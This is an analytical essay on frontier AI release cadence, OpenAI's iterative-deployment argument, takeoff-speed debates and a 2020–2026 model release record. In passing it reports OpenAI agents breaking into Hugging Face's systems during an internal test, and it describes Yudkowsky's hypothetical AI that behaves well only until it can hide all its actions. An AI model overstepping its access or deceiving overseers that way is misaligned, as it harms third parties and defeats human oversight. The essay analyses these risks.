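# Release cadence in frontier AI: do frequent small model releases prevent generation-scale jumps?

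## The claim that frequent small releases prevent sudden jumps

Release cadence is how often an AI company, or the AI industry as a whole, puts out new models. OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, keeps its name while the model behind it changes, sometimes within months, as it did from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. OpenAI has argued for years that releasing models often and in small steps is good for safety. If people encounter each improvement soon after it becomes possible, the argument goes, no single release should come as a shock, and both society and the engineers who try to make AI behave well can practise on weaker systems before they face stronger ones. Critics doubt that the steps are as small as they look. They think capability still increases in large jumps inside the companies, and that frequent releases mostly keep outsiders from noticing.

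### What a new version is

A chatbot runs on a language model, a large network of adjustable numbers called parameters. Companies train the model in phases. The first and broadest is pretraining, in which the network learns from a very large amount of text and other data. This produces a base model, which contains a lot of knowledge but works poorly as an assistant. Post-training then shapes the base model's skills and behaviour, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, get that ability largely from post-training.

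Companies can release several versions of one base model. A new version may come from a new base model, long additional post-training, or minor adjustments, and customers often can't tell which. A model generation is a set of models that share a major advance in training. Companies often, but not always, mark a new generation with a new whole number in the name.

A model is released when people outside the company can use it, whether through an app, through a programming interface for developers, or by downloading the parameters. The public frontier is the best capability in any publicly released model at a given date. A company's internal frontier is the best capability in any of its models, released or not. At a leading company, the internal frontier is usually ahead of the public one, since a model has to exist before anyone can release it. In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI announced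 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that internal tests of Astra, which the public could not yet use, indicated "significant advancements" in coding and cybersecurity. The internal-public gap is the distance between the two frontiers, measured in months or in capability.

### The GPT-2 release of 2019

In a staged release, a company releases a weaker version of a model, or gives fewer people access, before the full release. OpenAI was releasing models this way before it had a full theory of why. In February 2019 it presented GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version because it feared misuse. It released a version with 124 million parameters that month, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

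The intervals between releases gave researchers time to study the models. In its six-month follow-up on GPT-2 (2019), OpenAI said four research institutions were studying the models, including the full-size one that the public did not have. Cornell University was studying how easily machine-written text fools people, the Middlebury Institute how terrorists might use the model, the University of Oregon its biases, and the University of Texas whether software could detect its output.

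Some of this directly informed OpenAI's decision to release the full model. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. When OpenAI announced the final release in 2019, it cited the small size of that last gain as a reason for going ahead. It had also found "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it admitted that it could not know of every threat. The company therefore followed the policy closely by measuring the next step before taking it.

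OpenAI already had the full model when it released the smallest one, though, so staging made GPT-2's arrival more gradual for the public but not the advance inside the company. OpenAI also couldn't control the pace alone. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

### The argument OpenAI built on it

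OpenAI later named the policy iterative deployment, which meant releasing successive models early and learning from their use before building the next. Its experience with GPT-3, which outside developers could use from June 2020, strengthened its belief in the approach. In a review of its deployments about two years later, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most, and that it would have learned far less from research alone.

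OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) is the fullest early statement of this claim. It uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI systems "generally smarter than humans", and argues that a gradual transition to such systems is better than a sudden one because it gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and write regulation while the stakes are fairly low. It also argues that deploying weaker systems along the way should reduce the number of situations in which humanity has "one shot to get it right". Later summaries tend to omit the essay's reservations. OpenAI wrote that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the dangers of release came to outweigh the benefits, and that an AGI able to speed up its own development might cause major changes surprisingly quickly.

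Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) made the case differently, by contrasting two pictures of the future. In a "discontinuous world", AI goes from solving toy problems to solving world-changing ones in a single moment, and developers can prepare only by rehearsing for that moment, treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI said it had handled GPT-2 this way but had since given up that outlook. In a "continuous world", the first AGI is one more point in a series of ever more useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI concluded that in this world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

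The 2023 document presents frequent deployment as a way to make the transition gradual and so help prevent jumps. The 2025 document presents gradual progress as a fact about the technology that makes it possible to learn from deployment, an argument that loses its basis if big jumps do happen. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raised roughly this point when Nolan interviewed him for *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (2025). He said that iterative deployment works best when models come out very often with minor changes between them, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would differ so little.

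### Brundage's objection

The same article reported that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, liked most of the 2025 statement but thought it rewrote history. Brundage had been involved in the GPT-2 decision and co-wrote the report on that staged release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019). He argued that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI put the model out incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He also said that none of the caution had rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

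OpenAI's writing from the time supports him. Neither of its two follow-up posts from 2019 mentions AGI or a sudden leap. They deal with propaganda, spam, bias and detection. In the August post, OpenAI predicts that the problems of large models will grow over time, which suggests it wasn't expecting one decisive moment. However, OpenAI had built the full GPT-2 before the first stage, so the lessons of each stage could shape the next release but not the model itself.

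Brundage warned that if OpenAI remembers GPT-2 as a false alarm, anyone urging caution will need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and the default will be to "just keep shipping". *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, an article in The Decoder, noted that the new outlook also suited OpenAI's commercial strategy. The commercial benefit doesn't make the outlook wrong, but it is a reason to check it against evidence from outside the company.

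### The policy in 2026

OpenAI restated the policy in April 2026, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Our principles* that society has to contend with "each successive level of AI capability" and that this takes time. He called the old worry about GPT-2 misplaced but added that it had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, which concedes most of Brundage's point about the history. Altman also widened the idea to include defences across society, such as countermeasures that work against any new pathogen, which he called resilience. He did not present iterative deployment as the company's only safety strategy, and he expected periods in which AI developers and governments would have to solve serious problems before going further.

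Small public releases do not protect against harm that happens before release. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. One reason was that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. OpenAI explained that more capable models also bring more risk while the company is still developing and testing them.

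*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it "didn't quite meet the bar", the week after it paused training of its most advanced models. An October policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026), went further and called for "pacing the frontier" through joint action by AI companies and governments. None of this means abandoning iterative deployment. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described OpenAI and its rival Anthropic as slowing some releases and giving selected partners access first, but not stopping releases.

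The sharpest contrast with the "continuous world" came from OpenAI's own chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that on the current path the next few years would probably bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude". These jumps need not be sudden, because Pachocki was looking back over three years of progress and forward over several more, and large gains over years can still come in many small steps. But a reader of the 2025 statement would not have expected two of his other remarks. He wrote that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them, and that no one is prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence.

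### Three claims in one

OpenAI's case bundles together three claims that could be true or false separately.

**(a) Each public step is smaller than it would otherwise be.** For the average step, this is close to arithmetic. If the public frontier rises by 15 points in a year on some scale, three improvements average 5 points each and ten average 1.5. But a shock comes from the largest step, and the average is a poor guide to its size. For the same total rise, nine tiny updates and one enormous one have the same average as ten equal ones.

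**(b) Society uses the intervals between releases to adjust.** People have to notice what changed, work out what it means for them and act on it, and a faster cadence leaves them less time to do this for each release. OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that society finds ways to "co-evolve" with the technology, but also that the gap between how most people use AI and what AI can do is "immense". Such a gap after several years of iterative deployment suggests that giving people access to a capability is not enough to get them to absorb it.

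**(c) Alignment: the methods for making AI behave as intended improve with each release.** OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff access to a model built for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on what it had seen, and then restored limited use. It concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The case shows that real use can reveal what tests miss, but calling it iterative deployment stretches the term, because the lessons came from use inside the company and required no public release. Such lessons also may not fully carry over to the next model. The 2025 statement describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

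### The opposing view

Critics answer that releases don't show how progress happens inside a company. Suppose a company trains a model 12 points better than its last and then releases it as four versions, each 3 points better than the one before. The public sees gradual improvement, although the gain inside the company came all at once. Anyone who judges the pace of AI from releases alone will underestimate how abruptly the next gain could come. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz made a related argument against the 2025 statement, that AI goes through "phase changes" between models, after which the old precautions stop working or no longer fit the new threats. He listed GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research tool Deep Research as plausible past cases. The list reflects what felt discontinuous to a close observer, so it is weaker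 evidence than measurement would be. Mowshowitz still supported iterative deployment for the models of the time, and thought it could be great "if and only if" companies use it in part to find out when to stop.

### What would count as a jump

A generation-scale jump is a gain between two consecutive releases about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, or roughly 13 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index is a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Without a shared definition, the two sides can disagree about whether the same release was a jump.

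Version numbers are a poor measure of how much a model has improved, because companies choose them and no rule ties them to capability. All four sizes of GPT-2 carried the same name, though the largest had more than twelve times as many parameters as the smallest. A version change of only 0.1 can also accompany a large rise in test scores. On a capture-the-flag exercise, a security contest in which the player breaks into computer systems to find hidden markers, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to the OpenAI figures in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

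The near-tripling on a hacking exercise in three months was not necessarily a generation-scale jump, because the later model specialized in coding and one kind of test can't measure general capability. But an overall score averages many skills, so it can rise only a little while one of them improves sharply. For the people who defend computer networks, the near-tripling may be a shock whatever the overall score.

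## Theoretical arguments: when frequent releases can and cannot shrink a jump

Part of this disagreement is about arithmetic, and a simple model of one company is enough to settle that part without data. The rest depends on how capability grows inside companies and how large an effect a small gain in capability can have.

### A staircase that copies a curve

Let C(t) be the company's internal frontier on date t, in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A release on date t makes public the best model the company had on date t − L, where L is the lag. The release raises the public frontier to C(t − L), where it stays until the next release.

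The height of a step is the gain in C between the two moments at which the company copied the internal frontier. If it releases models on 1 April and 1 July, each with a two-month lag, the July step equals the internal frontier's gain between 1 February and 1 May. The largest public step is the largest of these gains, and a constant lag delays the steps without changing their height.

Now suppose C grows steadily by 14 points a year, roughly the rate measured recently. Yearly releases give steps of 14 points, quarterly releases 3.5 and monthly releases about 1.2. A generation-scale jump is 13 points, so a company can cause one without any breakthrough by waiting more than about eleven months between releases. OpenAI is therefore right that frequent releases make the steps smaller when progress is steady, and they shrink the largest step as well as the average one.

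The result is different when C rises suddenly. Suppose one training run turns out unusually well and C gains an extra 7 points almost at once. The first release to include that gain will jump by all 7 points, plus the ordinary growth since the previous release.

| Time between releases | Largest step, steady growth | Largest step, with a sudden 7-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 14 | 21 |
| Six months | 7 | 14 |
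| Three months | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| One month | 1.2 | 8.2 |

The last column never falls below 7, even with daily releases. If the company waits more than about five months between releases, the extra 7 points are enough to produce a generation-scale jump. A sudden rise of 13 points produces one on any schedule.

"Sudden" here means fast compared with the time between releases. If the extra 7 points build up evenly over three months, monthly releases can spread them over steps of about 3.5 points each, including ordinary growth, but they can't do this if the points arrive within a week.

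The company can still split a sudden rise by releasing deliberately weaker versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but this takes time. If it releases every quarter and allows no step above 5.25 points, ordinary growth takes up 3.5 of those points and leaves 1.75 for the backlog. The company then needs four releases, or about a year, to work through the extra 7 points. Until then, the public models improve in smaller steps but lag further behind the internal ones.

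Only releases that raise the frontier make its steps smaller. A cheaper model that is weaker than the current best makes releases more frequent but leaves the steps the same size. Other companies' releases also affect the size of the steps. If four equally capable companies each release once a year, three months apart, the public frontier rises in steps of 3.5 points, although a customer who stays with one company sees steps of 14. For the same reason, one company's staged releases do little to smooth the public frontier if an equally capable rival releases everything at once.

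### How the hidden gap grows

Immediately after a release, the internal frontier is ahead by the amount C grew during the lag, about the growth rate times the lag. At 14 points a year with a three-month lag, that is 3.5 points. The gap then widens until the next release, reaching 7 points with quarterly releases and about 4.7 with monthly ones. More frequent releases can bring this peak close to 3.5 points but no lower, because that much of the gap comes from the lag.

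If progress doubles to 28 points a year and the company keeps the same schedule, its quarterly steps grow to 7 points and the gap ranges from 7 to 14 points. The release dates alone would not show this change. To keep the gap at its old size, the company would have to halve both the time between releases and the lag. But it uses the lag to test finished models for dangers, so if progress speeds up, it must choose between a wider gap and less testing.

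AI may cause this kind of speed-up. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a path on which early AI systems speed up AI research a little, later ones speed it up more, and systems close to human level do most of it. The later stages therefore take much less time than the earlier ones. Capability rises without a sudden leap, but if models are released on a fixed schedule, each release is a bigger step than the one before.

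### Arguments that capability rises smoothly

The best-known argument against sudden jumps comes from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to work out how to build than the thing itself, so somebody will usually build the worse version first. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that a slightly less impressive version of an impressive thing is still pretty impressive. A world-changing AI should therefore follow one that was already changing the world quite a lot.

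"Takeoff" means the transition to AI far more powerful than today's. Christiano predicted a slow takeoff, which he defined as world output doubling over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, so even his slow takeoff would be extremely fast by ordinary standards.

Much of his essay reappears in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to overtake humans abruptly and disastrously. One of the quoted arguments is that if it is profitable to raise a large sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it would almost certainly have been profitable for someone else to raise half as much six months earlier for an AI that could merely transform the world.

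Human evolution is the most awkward precedent for the view that AI will improve gradually. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours but almost no technology, which suggests that a small improvement in design can bring an enormous gain in ability. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful in the way humans are. Engineers do try to make AI useful, so he expected its usefulness to grow more evenly.

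Christiano's argument is about the whole field at a time of heavy investment. He told Yudkowsky that it is easier to improve things on which people have spent little, and he expected the companies building the most powerful AI to be competing with an industry that had already spent trillions. An industry can advance smoothly even if each company in it advances in jumps, because the jumps can come at different times. So the smooth progress he predicted doesn't guarantee a smooth C for any particular company.

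Smooth progress can also become too fast for a fixed release schedule to keep the steps small. In the same debate, Christiano imagined AI doubling the speed of the whole field of AI research, then doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that. If gains on the capability index sped up at the same rate, quarterly steps would grow from 3.5 points to 7 with the first doubling and to 14 with the second. The public would then get a generation-scale jump every three months, even though progress was still continuous, as Christiano argued.

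### What the history of technology adds

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, checked how often other technologies had jumped. For *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), it collected 38 trends, including ship size, building height and the strength of chess programs. It measured each advance in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, that was 100 years of progress in five, and the group recorded a 95-year discontinuity.

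*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress at once and clearly broke with the earlier trend. They included nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph, which worked for about a month. A trend had one such jump per thousand years on average, but these jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress.

Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends it thought might contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate, rougher check of 50 technologies. It estimates that about four of them, or 8%, had jumps of this class, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' trends, and suggests that even 8% is too high.

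The low rate is a good reason to doubt that AI will go from toy to world-changing in one step. It tells us much less about generation-scale jumps, which are too small for AI Impacts to have counted. At 14 points a year, a 13-point jump is worth about eleven months of progress, while AI Impacts counted only jumps of at least ten years, or 140 points. It found no ten-year discontinuity in computer chess between 1984 and 2018, and Grace called the trend so smooth that a result four years ahead of it was "eye-catching". Four years at 14 points a year is 56 points, more than four times the distance from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so a technology can look very smooth in this data and still produce generation-scale jumps.

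Grace observed that the rate of progress changed sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace presented this as a quick observation that needed checking. If it applies to AI, a company that has just made an unusually large step should expect its next steps to be larger than usual too, unless it releases more often.

### Small steps across a threshold

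Yudkowsky accepted that powerful inventions usually have precursors, but denied that the precursors have a proportionate share of the effect. His main example in Yudkowsky and Christiano is the first nuclear reactor. An hour before the reactor first sustained a reaction, it was a pile of material that could almost do so.

Whether a nuclear chain reaction grows or dies out depends on its multiplication factor, the size of each generation of neutrons relative to the one before. At 0.999 the reaction dies out, while at 1.001 it grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 generations, so two nearly identical reactors can behave in opposite ways. Yudkowsky made the same point about the Wright brothers, whose earlier prototypes weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

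AI Impacts' historical research includes similar cases, such as the aeroplane. The Wright Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour. Grace calculated that if it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds. But aeroplanes lacked the range, so years of steady gains in speed made no difference to the Atlantic record until 1919, when the first non-stop flight went about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

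In the staircase model, the effect of a release depends on where the step lands as well as on its height. If a harm becomes possible at a certain capability level, a monthly step of 1.2 points can cross that level just as a yearly step of 14 can. But small steps make the level easier to locate. With monthly releases, the last harmless model is at most 1.2 points below the first harmful one, so engineers can compare two similar models and may be able to withdraw the newer one.

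This helps only if something visible happens near the threshold, and Yudkowsky gave an example in which nothing does. An AI that expects to hide 95% of what it does has a reason to behave well, because it would probably get caught, but that reason disappears once the AI is certain it can hide everything. The last safe release would look better behaved than it was, which would mislead the people using it. The example is hypothetical, but it shows that iterative deployment relies on the assumption that weaker systems fail in similar ways to stronger ones.

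In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts found thresholds a weak argument for expecting a jump. It imagined guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would spend up to a hundred times more to reach that speed, so buyers would get a far better gun at a far higher price, and value for money wouldn't jump much. Nuclear weapons offer some support for this reasoning, since they were a huge leap in explosive power per kilogram but not clearly in cost-effectiveness. The group also doubted that matching humans is a single threshold, because people differ in skill and tasks differ in difficulty.

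The gun example depends on the buyer paying for the improvement, so it's less reassuring about misuse. A criminal who uses a new chatbot to break into computers pays for a subscription, not for the research that made the break-in possible, and the company wasn't aiming for that threshold.

A different reply from AI Impacts gives iterative deployment its best theoretical support. It responds to people who expect a jump when human-level AI arrives because a company could copy it onto a very large number of computers almost immediately. AI Impacts answered that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread everywhere at once without causing a shock, because everyone already has a slightly worse one. This holds only if people have the slightly worse version, which frequent releases give them. If a company keeps its intermediate models to itself, their successor replaces something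 much worse, and the ease of copying makes the change bigger.

So the two sides are partly arguing about different curves. Yudkowsky said that OpenAI's coding model Codex had "suddenly popped into existence" compared with coding assistants that people could already use, and he explicitly excluded earlier prototypes inside OpenAI. Christiano replied that such models improve continuously as they get bigger, which is a claim about C.

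A commenter on Astral Codex Ten made a similar point about Google DeepMind's Go programs. The programs' playing strength may well have risen smoothly from 2014 to 2018 when measured inside the company's London office, while everyone else saw a few separate events. The commenter thought this made Christiano's view useless, because anyone can find some measure that looks smooth afterwards. That criticism is fair if nobody outside could have seen the smooth measure, but not if it was available beforehand. Grace pointed out that anyone tracking the speed of rockets in the 1950s could have predicted that intercontinental missiles would abruptly cut the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York, which fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

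### Whether early release avoids an overhang

In the model so far, releases copy C but do not change it. There are two arguments that release decisions also change C, and they have opposite implications.

OpenAI argued in a 2023 essay that getting to AGI soon would probably make the later stages slower, partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang". An overhang is capability that somebody could reach quickly because its inputs have built up unused. One reader gave an example in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. If researchers stopped for ten years while chips kept improving, a small cluster or even a laptop might be able to run the AGI they eventually built.

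Suppose, in the earlier example, that half of the 14 points a year comes from more and better chips and half from research, and that a company stops training and research for a year while chipmakers carry on. When it restarts, it can quickly gain the 7 points that the chips have made possible. This is the sudden 7-point rise in the table, and no release schedule can split it unless the company releases weaker versions of the model. The pause still leaves the company half a year behind, because it would otherwise have gained 14 points.

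This is why *Against "argument from overhang risk"* (2023) separates two claims that people often confuse. The example supports the claim that an overhang makes a pause less useful than it first appears. To show that an overhang makes a pause harmful overall, one would have to show that the sudden 7-point jump does more damage than the half-year delay prevents.

Readers also disagreed about what would create the overhang. One objected in the LessWrong discussion that short timelines would mean a large overhang, because companies would reach AGI long before they had spent as much on computing as they could, and would then have a lot of room to scale up quickly. OpenAI's claim works only if the build-up from waiting is the more dangerous one.

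The compute overhang argument has a more basic problem, which is that it concerns training rather than releases. A company that keeps training but stops releasing leaves no computing power unused. Its internal frontier keeps rising, so the internal-public gap grows. The argument therefore supports continuous development, and OpenAI needs a different one to justify frequent public releases.

One argument that frequent releases can shrink a jump is based on adoption. In the 2021 debate, Christiano thought a very fast takeoff was likely if people refused for a long time to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day became willing. The same could happen with products. If people first meet a capability years after it became possible, they may learn to use it, invest in it and misuse it all within a short time. Releasing models early reduces this overhang of unused capability.

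*Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* raised a separate objection to Altman's plans to expand chip production, arguing that someone worried about a compute overhang shouldn't be trying to increase the supply of compute. The author later added in the comments that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. The contradiction is somewhat less direct than it looks, because chips that a company uses as soon as it gets them never form an overhang. They make C steeper, which avoids one sudden rise but makes the steps larger throughout. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's stated preference for a slower takeoff.

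### Whether releases speed up the race

The opposite argument is that releases attract money and competitors, which makes everyone's capability grow faster. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accused OpenAI of "burning" timeline, meaning that each advance, even a harmless chatbot, brings dangerous AI closer and leaves alignment researchers less time to prepare.

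Alexander thought that a company serious about gradual change would release one AI, then wait for society to adapt to it and researchers to learn all they could from it before releasing another. OpenAI had instead launched ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot the following February, and was planning to announce GPT-4 within months. He wrote that the company was gradual only in the sense that it wasn't doing lots of research in secret and then releasing it all at once.

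OpenAI hadn't explained its reasoning in detail, so Alexander tried to reconstruct it. One possible argument was that researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones, so careful companies should stay ahead now and use up their lead by slowing down later, when the models become dangerous. Another was that if companies use up the easy improvements in algorithms today, later progress will depend on huge new computers, which take time to build and are hard to hide. He also considered that moving faster now might cause a frightening accident years before the real danger, which would give governments time to respond.

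He doubted all of these arguments. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's, so the lead that was supposed to allow a later slowdown kept disappearing. Alignment researchers told him they were already fully occupied with existing models. And each argument depended on companies and governments behaving well later, under more pressure than they faced at the time.

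In its essay, OpenAI had conceded the basic mechanism by listing "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion also pointed out that OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 described delaying that model's release to reduce acceleration. OpenAI made this delay for safety, even though it is the company best known for arguing that earlier releases are safer.

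In the staircase model with steady growth, the height of a step is the growth rate times the interval between releases. If growth is 14 points a year, moving from yearly to quarterly releases shrinks each step from 14 points to 3.5. Suppose the extra competition described in this objection raises growth by half, to 21 points a year. Quarterly steps are then 5.25 points, still far less than 14. Competition would have to quadruple growth, to 56 points a year, to cancel the effect of quarterly releases on step size.

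Alexander's objection is stronger against the other parts of OpenAI's case, because frequent releases could prevent jumps and still leave everyone less prepared. At 21 points a year, society and alignment researchers have 50% more to deal with each year, however many releases the company splits it into. With a three-month lag, the gap just after a release also grows from 3.5 points to 5.25.

The evidence for the race effect is also mostly about individual releases, especially ChatGPT, so it doesn't show that releasing often is worse than releasing rarely. A single 14-point step each year might alarm a company's rivals and excite its investors more than a 3.5-point step every quarter.

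### Whether to stage a step that is already small

Some people who follow AI companies' safety practices doubt that staging each release is worthwhile if frequent releases already keep the steps small. They observe that most releases barely advance the frontier, and that a company gains little from staging if it already tests its models thoroughly, leaves a margin for error and watches for misuse. This seems right for a step of 1 or 2 points that is far from any dangerous threshold.

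The doubt does not hold when a dangerous threshold is close, because even a small step may cross it. It also does not hold when the company's tests are poor. Giving a few trusted users early access can then reveal what the tests missed, while the group is still small enough to watch closely. A small overall step can also hide a large one in a single skill, such as hacking.

Sometimes the steps are small only because the company has been staging its releases. For example, the company that was spreading a sudden 7-point rise over four quarterly releases still has 5.25 points in reserve after the first. If it concludes from its modest public steps that staging is unnecessary and releases its best model the next quarter, that release will be a step of 8.75 points.

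## The release record from GPT-3 to late 2026

Frequent releases can keep steps small only if enough of them raise the public frontier. The table lists the main releases of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models, and leaves out most smaller and cheaper versions. N marks a new whole-number version. P marks a point update, in which only the figure after the decimal point changes. L marks a release to selected users. O marks any other main release, such as a model with a separate name or a second model under a number already in use.

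| Period | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3, June (N, L at first) | | |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT, November (P) | | |
| 2023 | GPT-4, March (N); GPT-4 Turbo, November (O) | Claude 1, March (N); Claude 2, July (N); Claude 2.1, November (P) | 1.0 Pro, December (N) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o, May (O); o1-preview, September (O); o1, December (O) | Claude 3, March (N); 3.5 Sonnet, June (P); new 3.5 Sonnet, October (O) | 1.5 Pro, April (P); 2.0 Flash, December (N) |
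| 2025 | GPT-4.5, February (P); GPT-4.1, April (P); o3, April (O); GPT-5, August (N); GPT-5.1, November (P); GPT-5.2, December (P) | 3.7 Sonnet, February (P); Claude 4, May (N); Opus 4.1, August (P); Sonnet 4.5, September (P); Opus 4.5, November (P) | 2.5 Pro, March (P); 3 Pro, November (N) |
| January–March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February (P); GPT-5.4, 5 March (P) | Opus 4.6, 5 February (P) | 3.1 Pro, 19 February (P) |
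| April–June 2026 | GPT-5.5, 23 April (P) | Mythos Preview, early April (L); Opus 4.7, 16 April (P); Opus 4.8, 28 May (P); Fable 5, 9 June (N) | 3.5 Flash, 19 May (P) |
| July–September 2026 | GPT-5.6, 9 July (P, L at first); GPT-6 Astra, 3 September (N, L at first); GPT-6 Sol, 22 September (O); GPT-6.1 Sol, 29 September (P) | Opus 5, 24 July (O); Fable 5.1, 1 September (P); Opus 5.5, 22 September (P) | 3.6 Flash, 21 July (P); 3.7 Flash, 13 August (P); 3.8 Flash, 2 September (P) |
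| October–November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November (P) | Fable 5.2, 9 November (P) | 4 Argon, 13 October (N); 4 Carbon, 28 October (L); 4 Neon, 18 November (O) |

Google's cheaper Flash models appear in the 2026 rows because Google released no larger Gemini model between 19 February and 13 October. Most of the Claude dates since August 2025 come from Anthropic's *Release notes*, and the Gemini dates up to Gemini 4 Argon come from Google's notes for developers. A dataset by Epoch AI is the best single source for many of the other dates, though some of its entries are a few days off. For example, it lists Claude 3 Opus under 29 February 2024, the date in the model's version name, but Anthropic launched it on 4 March.

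### Whole numbers and point updates

OpenAI took 33 months to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 13 from GPT-5 to GPT-6. Anthropic and Google show no such speed-up. Anthropic's whole-number versions came about 4, 8, 15 and 13 months apart, and Google's about 12, 11 and 11. All three companies now take roughly a year between whole-number versions.

There are now more point updates between generations. OpenAI released six between GPT-5 and GPT-6, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6. This would be expected if OpenAI were dividing a year's progress into smaller releases, provided that the point updates account for their share of the improvement.

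Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes Fable 5 as the start of its "5th model generation", but counting by version number can mislead. GPT-4.1 came out two months after GPT-4.5. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a better model and kept the name. Gemini 2.5 Pro could be counted as one release or five, because it came out as an experimental model on 25 March 2025, as a paid preview on 4 April, as new previews on 6 May and 5 June, and as a stable version on 17 June.

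### How often companies release models

Two figures for the pace of releases differ widely because they are counts of different things. One uses data from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and covers five US companies. The other covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. The table below adds two more counts, calculated from Anthropic's and Epoch AI's dates.

| What the count covers | Earlier gap | Later gap |
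|---|---|---|
| Five US companies (median) | 37.5 days in 2023 | 11 days in early 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic (average) | 73 days in 2023 | 18 days in 2026 |
| Claude Opus versions only (average) | 86 days, May 2025 to February 2026 | 57 days, February to September 2026 |
| Releases by any company that set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (average) | 52 days in 2025 | 56 days in 2026, to mid-August |

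The second row comes from an animated chart that spread on X in September 2026. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported the chart and added its own tally of 14 flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic in the first 265 days of the year, or one every 19 days. The chart's 2023 figure of 73 days equals a year divided by five, which matches the two companies' five main releases that year: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1.

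Adding companies to a count shortens the gap between releases even if no company speeds up. Five companies that each release a model every 55 days, on evenly staggered dates, together produce a new model every 11 days. 新智元 also counted at least 28 flagships from ten Chinese developers over the same 265 days, which brings the combined gap down to about six days.

Clustered releases can pull the median gap well below the average. Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra came out on 1, 2 and 3 September 2026, and Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. The gaps are 1, 1 and 19 days, so the median is one day and the average is seven.

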